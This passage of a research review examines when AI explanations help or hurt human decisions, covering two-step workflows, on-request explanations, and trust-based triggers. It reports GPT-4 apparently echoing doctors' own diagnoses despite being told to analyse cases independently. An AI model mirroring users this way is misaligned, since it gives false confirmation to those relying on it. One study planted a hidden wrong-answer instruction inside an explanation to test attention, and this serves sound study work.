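The visual puzzles don't fit this account well. People solved only a quarter of them without help, and checking an answer should have been easier, because an explanation that states a rule, such as one more triangle in each row, can be compared with the picture. Yet people with LLM explanations had the lowest error recovery of any group with AI support. The account could still hold if, as Cohen and colleagues suggest, turning a sentence back into shapes takes effort, just as following written directions through a maze does. LSAT readers don't have to do this, because both the problem and the explanation are in words.

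The LSAT result poses a different problem for the account, because its supporters had expected such explanations to help little. Fok and Weld had said that the explanations in an earlier LSAT experiment didn't let readers verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues had suggested that they were too complicated. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that experiment, and these helped much less than the LLM's.

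This may be because Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four answer options for the LSAT questions, but only for the logic behind the best option for the puzzles. Fok and Weld had predicted that such a difference would matter. They gave the example of a maze where the task is to find the nearest of three exits. A path to the AI's chosen exit does little to show that it is the nearest, they argued, but paths to all three let the reader compare them. The LSAT result fits that prediction, although nobody has varied the number of options explained while keeping everything else the same. The LSAT explanations also resemble the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested.

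These replies are reasonable, but they came after the results. If researchers can always decide afterwards that an explanation was easy or hard to check, no result can disprove the account. To test it, they could first measure how long people take to check an answer with the explanation and how long they take to solve the problem without it, and then predict where the explanation will help.

The account also does not easily explain why some explanations do harm. If an explanation is too hard to check, the reader should be no worse off than with the answer alone, as happened with the written maze directions. But explanations increased agreement with wrong answers in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and in those on student grades and income. The obvious alternative is that explanations persuade, because people take the presence of reasons as a sign that the answer is good. Kim and colleagues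 found that when Theta's answer was wrong, an explanation raised ratings of how well Theta had justified it from about 2.8 to 5.5 out of 7, about as high as when the answer was right. The explanation also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%.

The deliberately persuasive explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* were no more effective than the neutral ones, so if explanations do work by persuading readers, the effect doesn't seem to depend much on rhetoric. The two accounts can also both be true, since the same explanation can make an answer easier to check and make checking seem unnecessary.

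A third possibility is that results on the puzzles and the LSAT questions differed because different models were used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which explained the puzzles, sometimes miscounted the shapes, so Cohen and colleagues had to give it the correct numbers. ChatGPT-5, a newer model, explained the LSAT questions and may have written better explanations. The probabilities also came from different models. On the puzzles, the specialised network often spread them over several options, which gave readers a reason for doubt. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

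Even within the puzzle experiment, the model varied between groups. Cohen and colleagues chose ten puzzles separately for each group with AI support, to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%. So people who read LLM explanations saw Claude's mistakes, while people who saw probabilities saw the network's, and one set may have been easier to spot. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effects of task, model and explanation. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would have to give every group the same problems and the same wrong answers, and change only the explanation.

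## Whether readers should judge for themselves first

Most of the experiments in the last section compared an explanation with no explanation. A designer who decides to show one must also choose when it appears, and "when" can mean five things:

- **Relative to the reader's own judgment.** A doctor can read the explanation before she has formed a view of the patient, or after she has written down a diagnosis.
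- **Relative to the AI's answer.** The explanation can come before the AI's diagnosis, together with it or after it.
- **Relative to an action.** Software that orders drugs can explain an order while the doctor can still stop it, or afterwards.
- **Relative to a request.** The explanation can appear automatically, or only when the doctor asks for it.
- **Relative to signs of doubt.** The software can show an explanation only in some cases, for example when the AI is unsure.

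*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) mentions another proposal for timing, which is to explain an event before, during or after it happens, depending on how much attention the recipient has.

If a hospital hides an AI's explanation until the doctor has made her own diagnosis, it normally hides the AI's answer too. Because the two are often delayed together, it is hard to learn from existing experiments whether readers should judge for themselves before they see an explanation.

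### The argument for judging first

In a one-step workflow, the doctor sees the patient's record and the AI's diagnosis together. In a two-step workflow, she records her own diagnosis, then sees the AI's and can revise hers. The argument for two steps runs roughly as follows:

1. People who see an answer before they have formed their own view tend to stay close to it.
2. If the doctor judges first, the AI's answer cannot influence that first judgment.
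3. If the AI then disagrees with her, she has a reason to look at the case and the explanation more carefully.
4. She will change her mind when the AI's reasons are good and keep her answer when they are not.
5. She will therefore accept fewer wrong answers, and no fewer right ones.

The first premise rests on anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Psychologists have found it in many kinds of judgment, so it probably affects how people use AI advice too.

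The third premise is that people tend to avoid thinking hard. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, start from the theory that people make most decisions with quick rules of thumb and only occasionally reason carefully, because doing so is slow and tiring. They suggest that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* cites a review of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Medicine has long used "cognitive forcing functions" to interrupt quick thinking at the moment of decision. Examples include checklists and rules that doctors must explicitly exclude an alternative diagnosis. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis before they see the AI's is another such function.

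The fourth premise is the weakest, because people can become committed to their first answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) list several reasons in *Who Goes First?*. People don't like to waste work they have done, they feel uncomfortable holding conflicting beliefs, and they favour evidence for what they already think. They may also regret reversing a decision more than keeping one, even when the reversal led to a better result. In a two-step workflow, the doctor might therefore anchor on her own answer instead of the AI's. She would then reject more of the AI's answers, both wrong and right.

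### Fewer wrong suggestions accepted

Buçinca and colleagues tested the argument with 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right about the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. It explained each suggestion by listing the ingredients it had recognised, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour.

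Some designs showed participants the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was unsure. In one of the three forcing designs, participants had to choose first and could then revise their choice. In another they had to wait 30 seconds for the AI, and in the third they had to click a button to see its suggestion. Each person tried two designs. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

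| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 points, but people still did much worse on these meals than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. Buçinca and colleagues did not report this comparison. The difference may be due to chance, or forcing may also have made people reject some good advice.

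The figures combine all three forcing designs. The researchers found no significant differences among them, but that doesn't show that judging first works as well as the other two. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) did find a difference between forcing functions. People reviewing an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks missed significantly more errors with a function called "WhatIf" than with one called "Assumptions".

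On a five-point scale, people also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). On average, they trusted the system slightly less and were slightly less willing to use it often, but these differences were not significant. The differences were clearer among the half of participants who said they enjoyed demanding mental work. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while the other half's ratings barely changed.

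People who enjoyed mental work also benefited more. When the AI was wrong, they got the whole task right for 11% of meals, up from 2%. For the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. So the people who benefited most from the forcing designs liked them least. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

### Specialists who rarely changed their minds

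Experts doing their own job might behave differently from online volunteers. Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays of 40 dogs and report which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI gave its confidence in every finding, without explanations, and put a red flag on those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this information from the start, and eight saw it only after making their own diagnoses.

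Radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the one-step workflow and 89% in the two-step workflow. Both figures are high mainly because most findings were absent from most X-rays. The AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have agreed with it 89% of the time. The flagged findings are more informative, and radiologists reported 71% of them in the one-step workflow and 65% in the two-step workflow.

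The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% threshold, where the AI's confidence was almost the same but only some findings had a flag.

| AI's confidence | Reported, one-step | Reported, two-step |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 59%, no flag | 20% | 25% |
| 60% to 65%, flag | 48% | 40% |

The share of findings that radiologists reported rose by 28 points at the threshold in the one-step workflow, but only 15 points in the two-step workflow. Most of the AI's extra influence in the one-step workflow was on findings that are not dangerous to the animal. For critical findings, the two groups reported nearly the same share of what the AI had flagged (67% and 65%), perhaps because the radiologists looked harder for these.

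After seeing the AI's assessment, the eight radiologists in the two-step workflow changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5% of those the AI disagreed with. They may have been attached to their first answers, but they may also have had good reason to trust their own training. Fogliato and colleagues add that it takes effort to reopen a case one has just finished.

The researchers also separately analyzed findings on which they expected specialists to agree, because the correct answers were most reliable there. When the AI was right, radiologists were correct 96% of the time in the one-step workflow and 94% in the two-step workflow. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 62% and 66% of the time, respectively. At these rates, the one-step workflow is more accurate overall if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. The differences are small for a study with 19 people,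 so the exact threshold is uncertain.

Radiologists who judged first found the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. They also rated it lower for speeding up their work (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2), although both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. One participant complained of having to take "an extra step to 'ignore' it" when the AI raised a false alarm. If a hospital requires doctors to judge first, they may therefore stop paying attention to the AI.

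Earlier experiments with non-experts had mixed results, according to Fogliato and colleagues. In one by Green and Chen, people who predicted first were slightly more accurate overall. Another found neither anchoring nor any difference in accuracy.

### An experiment in which judging first made overreliance worse

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) varied the workflow and whether participants saw an explanation, with one group for each of the four combinations. They analysed data from 298 people, who imagined working in a university's student support office. Participants read the grades, family background and tuition payments of 15 students and predicted who would drop out. A simulated AI also made a prediction for each student, and was wrong about four of them. For half the participants, it also listed the three facts that best fitted its prediction and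 highlighted them in green or red.

People who judged first, in the two-step workflow, accepted more of the wrong predictions than people in the one-step workflow (p = .001). Their odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high. For example, if people in the one-step workflow accepted 40% of the wrong predictions, people in the two-step workflow would accept about 51%. The explanations had no significant effect on overreliance in either workflow.

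Explanations did affect reported trust, but the direction depended on the workflow. In the two-step workflow, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. In the one-step workflow, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. An experiment that used only one workflow would therefore have given a misleading picture of whether explanations raise trust. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who have already studied a case may find an explanation more convincing because they recognise their own reasoning in it.

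They also suggest that people who had spent time on their own choice were more open to the AI's prediction afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier paper by the same team, in which people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to change it.

The kind of error the AI made may explain more. In the meal experiment, the AI failed to recognise an ingredient. Someone who had already noticed the rice on the plate could see that it was missing from the AI's list. The students' records contained no such clue. The explanation always listed facts that supported the AI's prediction, and a student with poor grades and unpaid fees may still graduate. Judging first may help mainly when looking at the case gives readers something to check the AI against. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' view that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easy, but no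 experiment has tested this idea for the two workflows.

The result may also depend on the four students about whom the AI was wrong, who were the same for everyone.

### What people do with an explanation after they have answered

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, shows how people treat explanations in a two-step workflow. It used the same task, and all 283 people analysed made their own judgement before seeing the AI's prediction. Some then saw only the prediction. The others also saw which facts had mattered most, as highlights in the student's record, a bar chart or a written text. Judging by group sizes, about half of these people probably also took part in the 2026 experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

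Compared with people who had no explanation, those with highlights took 1.9 times as long over their second decision, those with a bar chart 3.2 times and those with a text 4.0 times. Much of this is the time it takes to read a text, so it does not show that people thought harder.

When the AI agreed with their first answer, people spent only about half as long (54%) on the second decision, whatever the kind of explanation. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. All of them had already chosen the same answer as the AI, so they had little reason to read on.

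This is a problem for the two-step workflow when the reader and the AI make the same mistake. In the earlier example of a doctor with 100 patients, she and the AI both started with the wrong diagnosis for eight of them. Judging first can't help her in those cases, and the AI's agreement may persuade her to skip an explanation that would have shown her the error. But disagreement did make people spend more time, as the argument's third premise predicts.

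When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But they still rejected about half of the corrections they needed and gave up about a third of the right answers it disputed.

The written text changed minds most often, but mainly among people who had never used AI. When the AI disagreed with these people, they switched 77% of the time if it was right and 73% if it was wrong. People who had used AI switched 51% and 37% of the time, respectively. These subgroups are small, and the researchers did not formally test the differences. Still, the text seems to have persuaded newcomers without helping them see when the AI was wrong. The text resembled an LLM's explanation more than the highlights or the chart did.

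How firmly people hold to a first answer also depends on what kind of mistake they fear. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024), non-experts judged photographs of skin for signs of cancer before seeing an AI's answer. They were more willing to risk a false alarm than a missed cancer, so their response to the AI depended on their first answer. Participants who saw the AI's confidence as a frequency (how often it was right in similar cases), adjusted to match its real accuracy, seemed less inclined to favour their first answer. Showing the same adjusted confidence as a probability had no clear benefit.

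### A trial with explanations from an LLM

Unlike the experiments above, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used prose from an LLM. In this randomised trial, 70 American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they gave possible diagnoses with evidence for and against them, a final diagnosis and the next steps. A customised version of GPT-4 wrote its own analysis, and could also compare it with the doctor's and criticise both. One group consulted GPT-4 from the start, while the other first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases.

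| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources only | 75% |
| GPT-4 first | 85% |
| Doctor first | 82% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% to 90%, depending on the calculation |

Doctors did better with either workflow than with ordinary resources, and the difference between the two workflows was not significant (p = .22). The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, notes that the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points and could have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = .026).

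GPT-4 alone scored higher than doctors with ordinary resources, so any workflow that made doctors follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. Higher scores therefore don't show that seeing the AI's advice first improves judgment. The researchers did not report how often doctors accepted its wrong advice.

The doctors who judged first were much more willing to revise their answers than the radiologists had been. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted GPT-4 and fell in 12. One reason may be that a doctor can add a missing test to a list without admitting that her first answer was wrong, while a radiologist who changes "absent" to "present" has to reverse hers. GPT-4's prose may also have given the doctors more to consider than the radiologists got from a red flag and a percentage, but the trial had no group that saw GPT-4's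 answers without its reasons.

The trial revealed another problem with judging first. Doctors in the doctor-first group pasted their own answers into GPT-4 along with the case. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often seemed not to. In a sample of 29 cases from this group, GPT-4's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. The figure was only 3% when GPT-4 had not seen a doctor's answers.

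This undermines the second premise of the argument, because the doctor's first judgment influenced the AI's answer, even though she made it before seeing that answer. If she suspects heart disease and the model then argues for it, she may take its agreement as confirmation, although the model might have said something else without her suggestion. Software can avoid this by having the model write its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer, and showing her the analysis only after she has answered.

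### How to isolate the timing of the explanation

These experiments provide little evidence about the best time to show an explanation, because none of them varied its timing separately from that of the AI's answer. The radiology study had no explanations. Buçinca and colleagues delayed the suggestion and the explanation together, as did Everett and colleagues. The 2026 experiment by Spillner and colleagues comes closest to separating the two, because it had groups with and without explanations in both workflows. It can show whether an explanation has a different effect when people have judged first, but not what would happen if people saw the answer immediately and the explanation later.

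The staged puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues separated the answer from the explanation, but always showed them in the same order. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* kept the AI's suggestion in place and varied only whether people saw no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. To test timing, researchers would likewise have to keep the answer in place and vary only when the explanation appears.

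One way would be to have everyone judge each case twice, in one of five groups:

| Group | Before the first judgment | Before the second judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Answer and explanation | Nothing new |
| B | Answer | Explanation |
| C | Answer | Nothing new |
| D | Nothing from the AI | Answer and explanation |
| E | Nothing from the AI | Answer |

Comparing the final judgments of groups A and B would show the effect of the explanation's timing, because both groups see the answer at the start and have the same information by the end. Comparing A with C would show what the explanation adds when people see everything at once, and comparing D with E would show what it adds after people have judged for themselves. Many studies in effect compare only A with D, so they can't separate the effect of the answer's timing from the effect of the explanation's timing.

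The LLM would have to write its answers and explanations in advance, so that they were the same for every group and could not echo what participants said. The experiment would also need about 385 independent judgments of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong answers that people accept. If each person saw four wrong answers, that would mean about 100 people per group, and more in practice, because judgments by the same person tend to be similar.

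No group in the table reads the explanation, then judges, and then sees the AI's answer. An ordinary explanation would give the answer away, since a doctor who reads why a patient's symptoms point to heart disease also learns the AI's diagnosis. To test this order, researchers would need explanations that present the evidence without revealing the conclusion.

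## Showing explanations on request or only in selected cases

Reading explanations takes time, and in several experiments explanations made people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. A designer can have the tool show an explanation only when the reader asks for one, the reader disagrees with the AI, the reader's trust is very low or very high, or the AI is unsure. In many experiments on these triggers, the trigger controlled both the AI's answer and its explanation, or only the answer.

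### When the reader asks

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man. A real face-recognition program also gave an answer and was right for 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that the program could be wrong, but not how often. None of the experiments used explanations in prose.

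In one experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs each. For half of the pairs, the AI's answer appeared immediately. For the other half, people had to press a key to see it, which they did 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. When the AI was right, people's odds of being correct were 1.5 times as high if they asked for its answer as when it appeared automatically, and 0.72 times as high if they didn't ask. When the AI was wrong, people did best if they hadn't asked.

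People followed the AI more when they had requested its answer. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask when they can't decide, so they have little reason to resist the answer.

The result was different when 77 other people always saw the AI's answer and could request only a percentage similarity rating. The AI counted any pair rated above 60% as a match. People requested the rating for 12.6% of pairs, and more often when the AI was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). Those who requested it followed the AI less. When the AI was right, their odds of being correct were 0.70 times the odds when the rating appeared automatically. When the AI was wrong, people did best on average after requesting the rating, but there were too few such cases to rule out chance.

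A request for an explanation is more like this second situation, because the reader usually has the answer already. A doctor who asks why an AI suggests heart disease may be asking because she doubts it. A percentage gives her no reasons, and a written explanation might settle her doubts, rightly or wrongly. According to Kokje and colleagues, *Navigating Transparency* (Papenkordt, 2024) found the opposite pattern when people requested explanations while classifying objects. Requesting one made people rely on the AI more, so they rejected fewer right answers but accepted just as many wrong ones.

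These comparisons can't show that asking for an explanation changed anyone's behaviour, because people chose when to ask and probably asked about the pairs they found hardest. It is fairer to compare the two arrangements as a whole, and accuracy was about the same in both.

### What readers think an explanation is worth

Explanations on request work well only if people ask for them when they would help. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) gives reason to doubt that they do. Participants played loan officers who used an AI's predictions to decide on real loans of $10,000. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could.

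Some people seem to have avoided the explanations deliberately. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than others to see the prediction but more likely to skip the explanation, especially after learning that it might involve the borrower's race or gender. In one version, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip it than participants with neutral pay. The difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced race and gender. These participants apparently preferred not to know that a profitable decision might be discriminatory. A bank that explains loan decisions only on request may therefore miss the cases that most need review.

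Other participants misjudged how useful an explanation would be. They saw a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the applicant had been out of work for two years, and said how much they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They then learned for free that the applicant had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they could now discount the label if the employment gap had caused it. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, and it rose (by 23.7%) only when the researchers led them through this reasoning.

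People may also want an explanation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), the registered plan for this experiment, separates the practical value of an explanation from curiosity and a sense of control. How often users click "explain" is therefore weak evidence of how much the explanations help them.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues report in *AI Transparency Paradox* that medical students who used GPT-4's advice underestimated by 23% how much its explanations would persuade them. Someone who expects to read an explanation critically may see no danger in asking for one.

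### When the reader disagrees with the AI

If software shows the AI's answer only when it differs from the user's, the user doesn't have to decide whether to ask for it. Kokje and colleagues tested this with 86 people, who judged some pairs without AI, some with the AI's answer shown immediately, and some with it shown only after they had given a different answer.

People were more accurate with either kind of help than without AI, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds. When people received advice only if they disagreed with the AI, their average accuracy was 93.17%, slightly above the AI's 92.5%.

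People kept a right answer 83.9% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed with them, and kept a wrong answer 40.8% of the time when it rightly disagreed. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they were no more confident after switching to a right answer than after making a mistake.

Kokje and colleagues conclude that people followed the AI less when it appeared only on disagreement, even when it was right. This is true of the answers people saw. They ended up agreeing with about 59% of the right ones, compared with about 94% when the AI always appeared. But the second figure includes all the easy pairs on which people would have agreed with the AI anyway. Counting every pair gives a different picture:

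| Mistakes per 1,000 pairs | AI always shown | AI shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right AI answer | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted a wrong AI answer after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so never saw its answer | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

When people saw the AI's answer only if their own differed from it, they rejected fewer of its right answers. They also accepted fewer wrong answers after seeing them, but mistakes that people and the AI had in common more than offset this, so people agreed with the AI's wrong answers 28 times per 1,000 pairs instead of 21. Kokje and colleagues describe the opposite trade-off for delayed advice in general, with less overreliance but more underreliance. The estimates for wrong answers are uncertain because the AI was wrong on only three of the pairs that each person saw per condition.

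Showing an explanation only when the user and the AI disagree would have the same problem. If a doctor and an AI both miss a heart condition, no explanation will appear, although one might have revealed the mistake. Kokje and colleagues had told participants how the display worked, so when no explanation appeared, participants could infer that the AI agreed with them.

### When trust is too low or too high

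The same explanation may help a reader who dismisses the AI's answers and mislead one who accepts them all. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore chose explanations based on how much the reader trusted the AI at that moment.

The participants were graduates, who answered school science questions with two options, and doctors, who diagnosed invented patients. Each worked through 30 problems. They answered on their own, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and could then revise their answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

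Trust predicted whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnosis when it differed from their own. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

In the adaptive version, people whose trust had fallen below 5 saw three or four sentences from GPT-4o supporting the AI's answer. People whose trust had risen above 8 saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong without rejecting it. The table shows the effects at those moments, compared with showing only the answer and confidence. The ranges cover the three combinations of task and AI.

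| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 13% to 31% fewer | – |
| Wrong answers accepted | – | 10% to 23% fewer |
| Both error rates added together | 9% to 38% lower | 19% to 36% lower |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 10% to 19% higher | 8% to 20% higher |

Showing these texts for every problem worked less well. Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate than showing none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw an explanation every time saw many misleading ones and stopped trusting them. Both groups did better with the two adaptive displays combined than with either alone.

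Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down, because readers had to wait 15 seconds after a supporting explanation appeared before they could answer. In a separate test, a 10-second pause with no text also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help, which suggests that the content of the supporting explanations mattered.

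The researchers then replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions. The model wrote ten reasoning traces for each question and gave the most common answer among them. People with low trust saw a trace that supported this answer, and people with high trust saw one that argued for the other option, if the model had written one.

| | Answer and confidence only | Text chosen by trust |
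|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large effects for prose explanations, but each group had only 30 people. The comparison also includes people only when their trust is very low or very high, and their trust depends partly on the texts they have already seen. The low-trust moments in the two groups may therefore involve different kinds of people.

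High trust can be justified, as Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a reader who rates their trust in it at 9 out of 10 is being reasonable, and most counter-explanations shown to that reader will be arguments against correct answers.

Another obstacle is that ordinary software has no direct measure of how much its users trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from events such as the AI's recent successes and failures. The best estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with the ratings people gave. When the methods were used to detect moments of low or high trust, none had an F1 score above 0.5. The F1 score combines the share of such moments that a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct, so a method that found half of the low-trust moments and was wrong in half of its detections would score 0.5. Software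 that mistook high trust for low trust could show a supporting explanation to someone who already trusts the AI too much.

Real tools would probably do worse, because the estimates of users' trust relied on the correct answer to every problem. A hospital may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right. It could ask doctors to rate their trust, but frequent questions would take up their time. The researchers also recommend telling users that the software is tracking their trust, since a company could use the same method to manipulate them.

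### When the AI is unsure or the reader is in a hurry

A doctor in an emergency room may not have time to consider every explanation, so it matters which ones she sees. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, using logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its explanation was a symptom that followed from the puzzle's rules and was easy to check.

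In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, and about half of them saw a timer. Some got the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, and others got them only after answering. In each pair of figures, the first is the result without the timer and the second is the result with it. A second-best medicine counts as half right in the score.

| | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Wrong or second-best advice accepted |
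|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% / 51% | 86 / 44 | – |
| Help immediately | 77% / 74% | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Help after answering | 79% / 76% | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |

When puzzles were timed, showing help immediately saved 14 seconds per puzzle compared with showing it after people had answered. Scores were about the same, but people accepted more bad advice with immediate help. It may therefore suit tasks with many small decisions, while a hospital worried about a few serious errors might accept the delay.

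The best choice also seemed to depend on the reader. Swaroop and colleagues used the term "overreliers" for the half of participants who accepted more bad advice. On hard puzzles with a timer, overreliers scored 55% with immediate help and 70% when they had to answer before getting help. The other participants scored about the same either way and were faster with immediate help. The researchers looked for these differences after collecting the data, so confirming them required a new experiment.

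Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) ran a study with 526 people, described in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. To identify people who overrely on AI, they gave everyone two easy puzzles with deliberately bad AI advice. In an earlier test, responses to two such puzzles had correctly classified 92% of people. Overreliers then got immediate help when the AI's confidence was high and no help when it was low. The others got some help with every puzzle.

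Overreliers were 3 points more accurate than the AI with this tailored display, but 3 points less accurate than the AI when they got immediate help on every puzzle. The tailored display made the other participants slower and did not significantly improve their accuracy. It also did not significantly improve accuracy across all participants.

The gain for overreliers is probably larger than a real tool could achieve. In the experiment, the AI's confidence was low exactly when its advice was wrong, so the software withheld every wrong answer from the people most likely to accept it. Real models sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence and right answers with low confidence. The software also withheld the answer and explanation together, so the result doesn't show the effect of hiding only the explanation.

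Showing help only sometimes can also change how people use it. In the 2024 experiment, people without a timer accepted more bad advice when they got immediate help on only some of the puzzles than when they got it on all of them. With a timer, this difference disappeared. Hiding some explanations to reduce overreliance may therefore lead readers to trust the remaining ones more.

Buçinca and Gajos used machine learning to train a system that chooses among kinds of help. According to Harvard's engineering school, people using the system in many cases outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

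### A rule for deciding when to show an explanation

Whether an explanation improves decisions on average depends on how often the AI is right and how the explanation changes people's acceptance of right and wrong answers. Suppose doctors answer a yes-or-no question with an AI's help. Without an explanation, they accept 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 80% and 60%.

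The explanation raises acceptance of right answers by 10 percentage points and of wrong ones by 20. Out of 100 patients, it adds nine correct decisions and two incorrect ones if the AI is right 90% of the time, but six correct and eight incorrect if the AI is right only 60% of the time. The explanation adds more correct decisions than incorrect ones only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time.

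In general, let a be the AI's accuracy, g the rise in acceptance of right answers and h the rise in acceptance of wrong ones. When both rise, the explanation improves accuracy if

a × g > (1 − a) × h, or equally a > h / (g + h)

This treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, h counts three times. In the illustration, the AI would then have to be right more than about 86% of the time (60/70).

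Khanna and colleagues' experiment provides real values for the rule. An earlier section gave the gain from explanations when the AI was right as 6.3 points, but *AI Transparency Paradox* reports it as 4.3 points, with a loss of 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. With these values, explanations help on average if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 73.4% of the time. The average gain is 0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6, or 1.9 points. The paper gives 3.2 points, which is 0.734 × 4.3 without the loss subtracted.

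Students who were unsure of the diagnosis before they saw the advice gained 13.8 points when the advice was right and lost 14.4 when it was wrong. At GPT-4's accuracy, they would gain about 6 points on average, more than the group as a whole, although the paper emphasises how vulnerable they are to wrong advice.

The software can also apply the rule case by case, using the AI's confidence instead of its average accuracy. In the illustration, it would hide the explanation whenever the AI's confidence was below 67%. Khanna and colleagues calculate that showing explanations only when they are likely to help, for example when the AI's confidence is high, would be worth 25% to 40% more than always showing them. No group in their experiment used such a display. It would require calibrated confidence scores, meaning that the AI is right in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence.

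The opposite policy suits a counter-explanation. If it lowers acceptance of right answers by 10 points and of wrong ones by 20, it helps only when the AI is right less than two thirds of the time. So when an AI is unsure, the software might hide the argument for its answer and show the argument against it. An explanation that raises acceptance of right answers and lowers acceptance of wrong ones is worth showing at any level of confidence, unless it takes too long to read.

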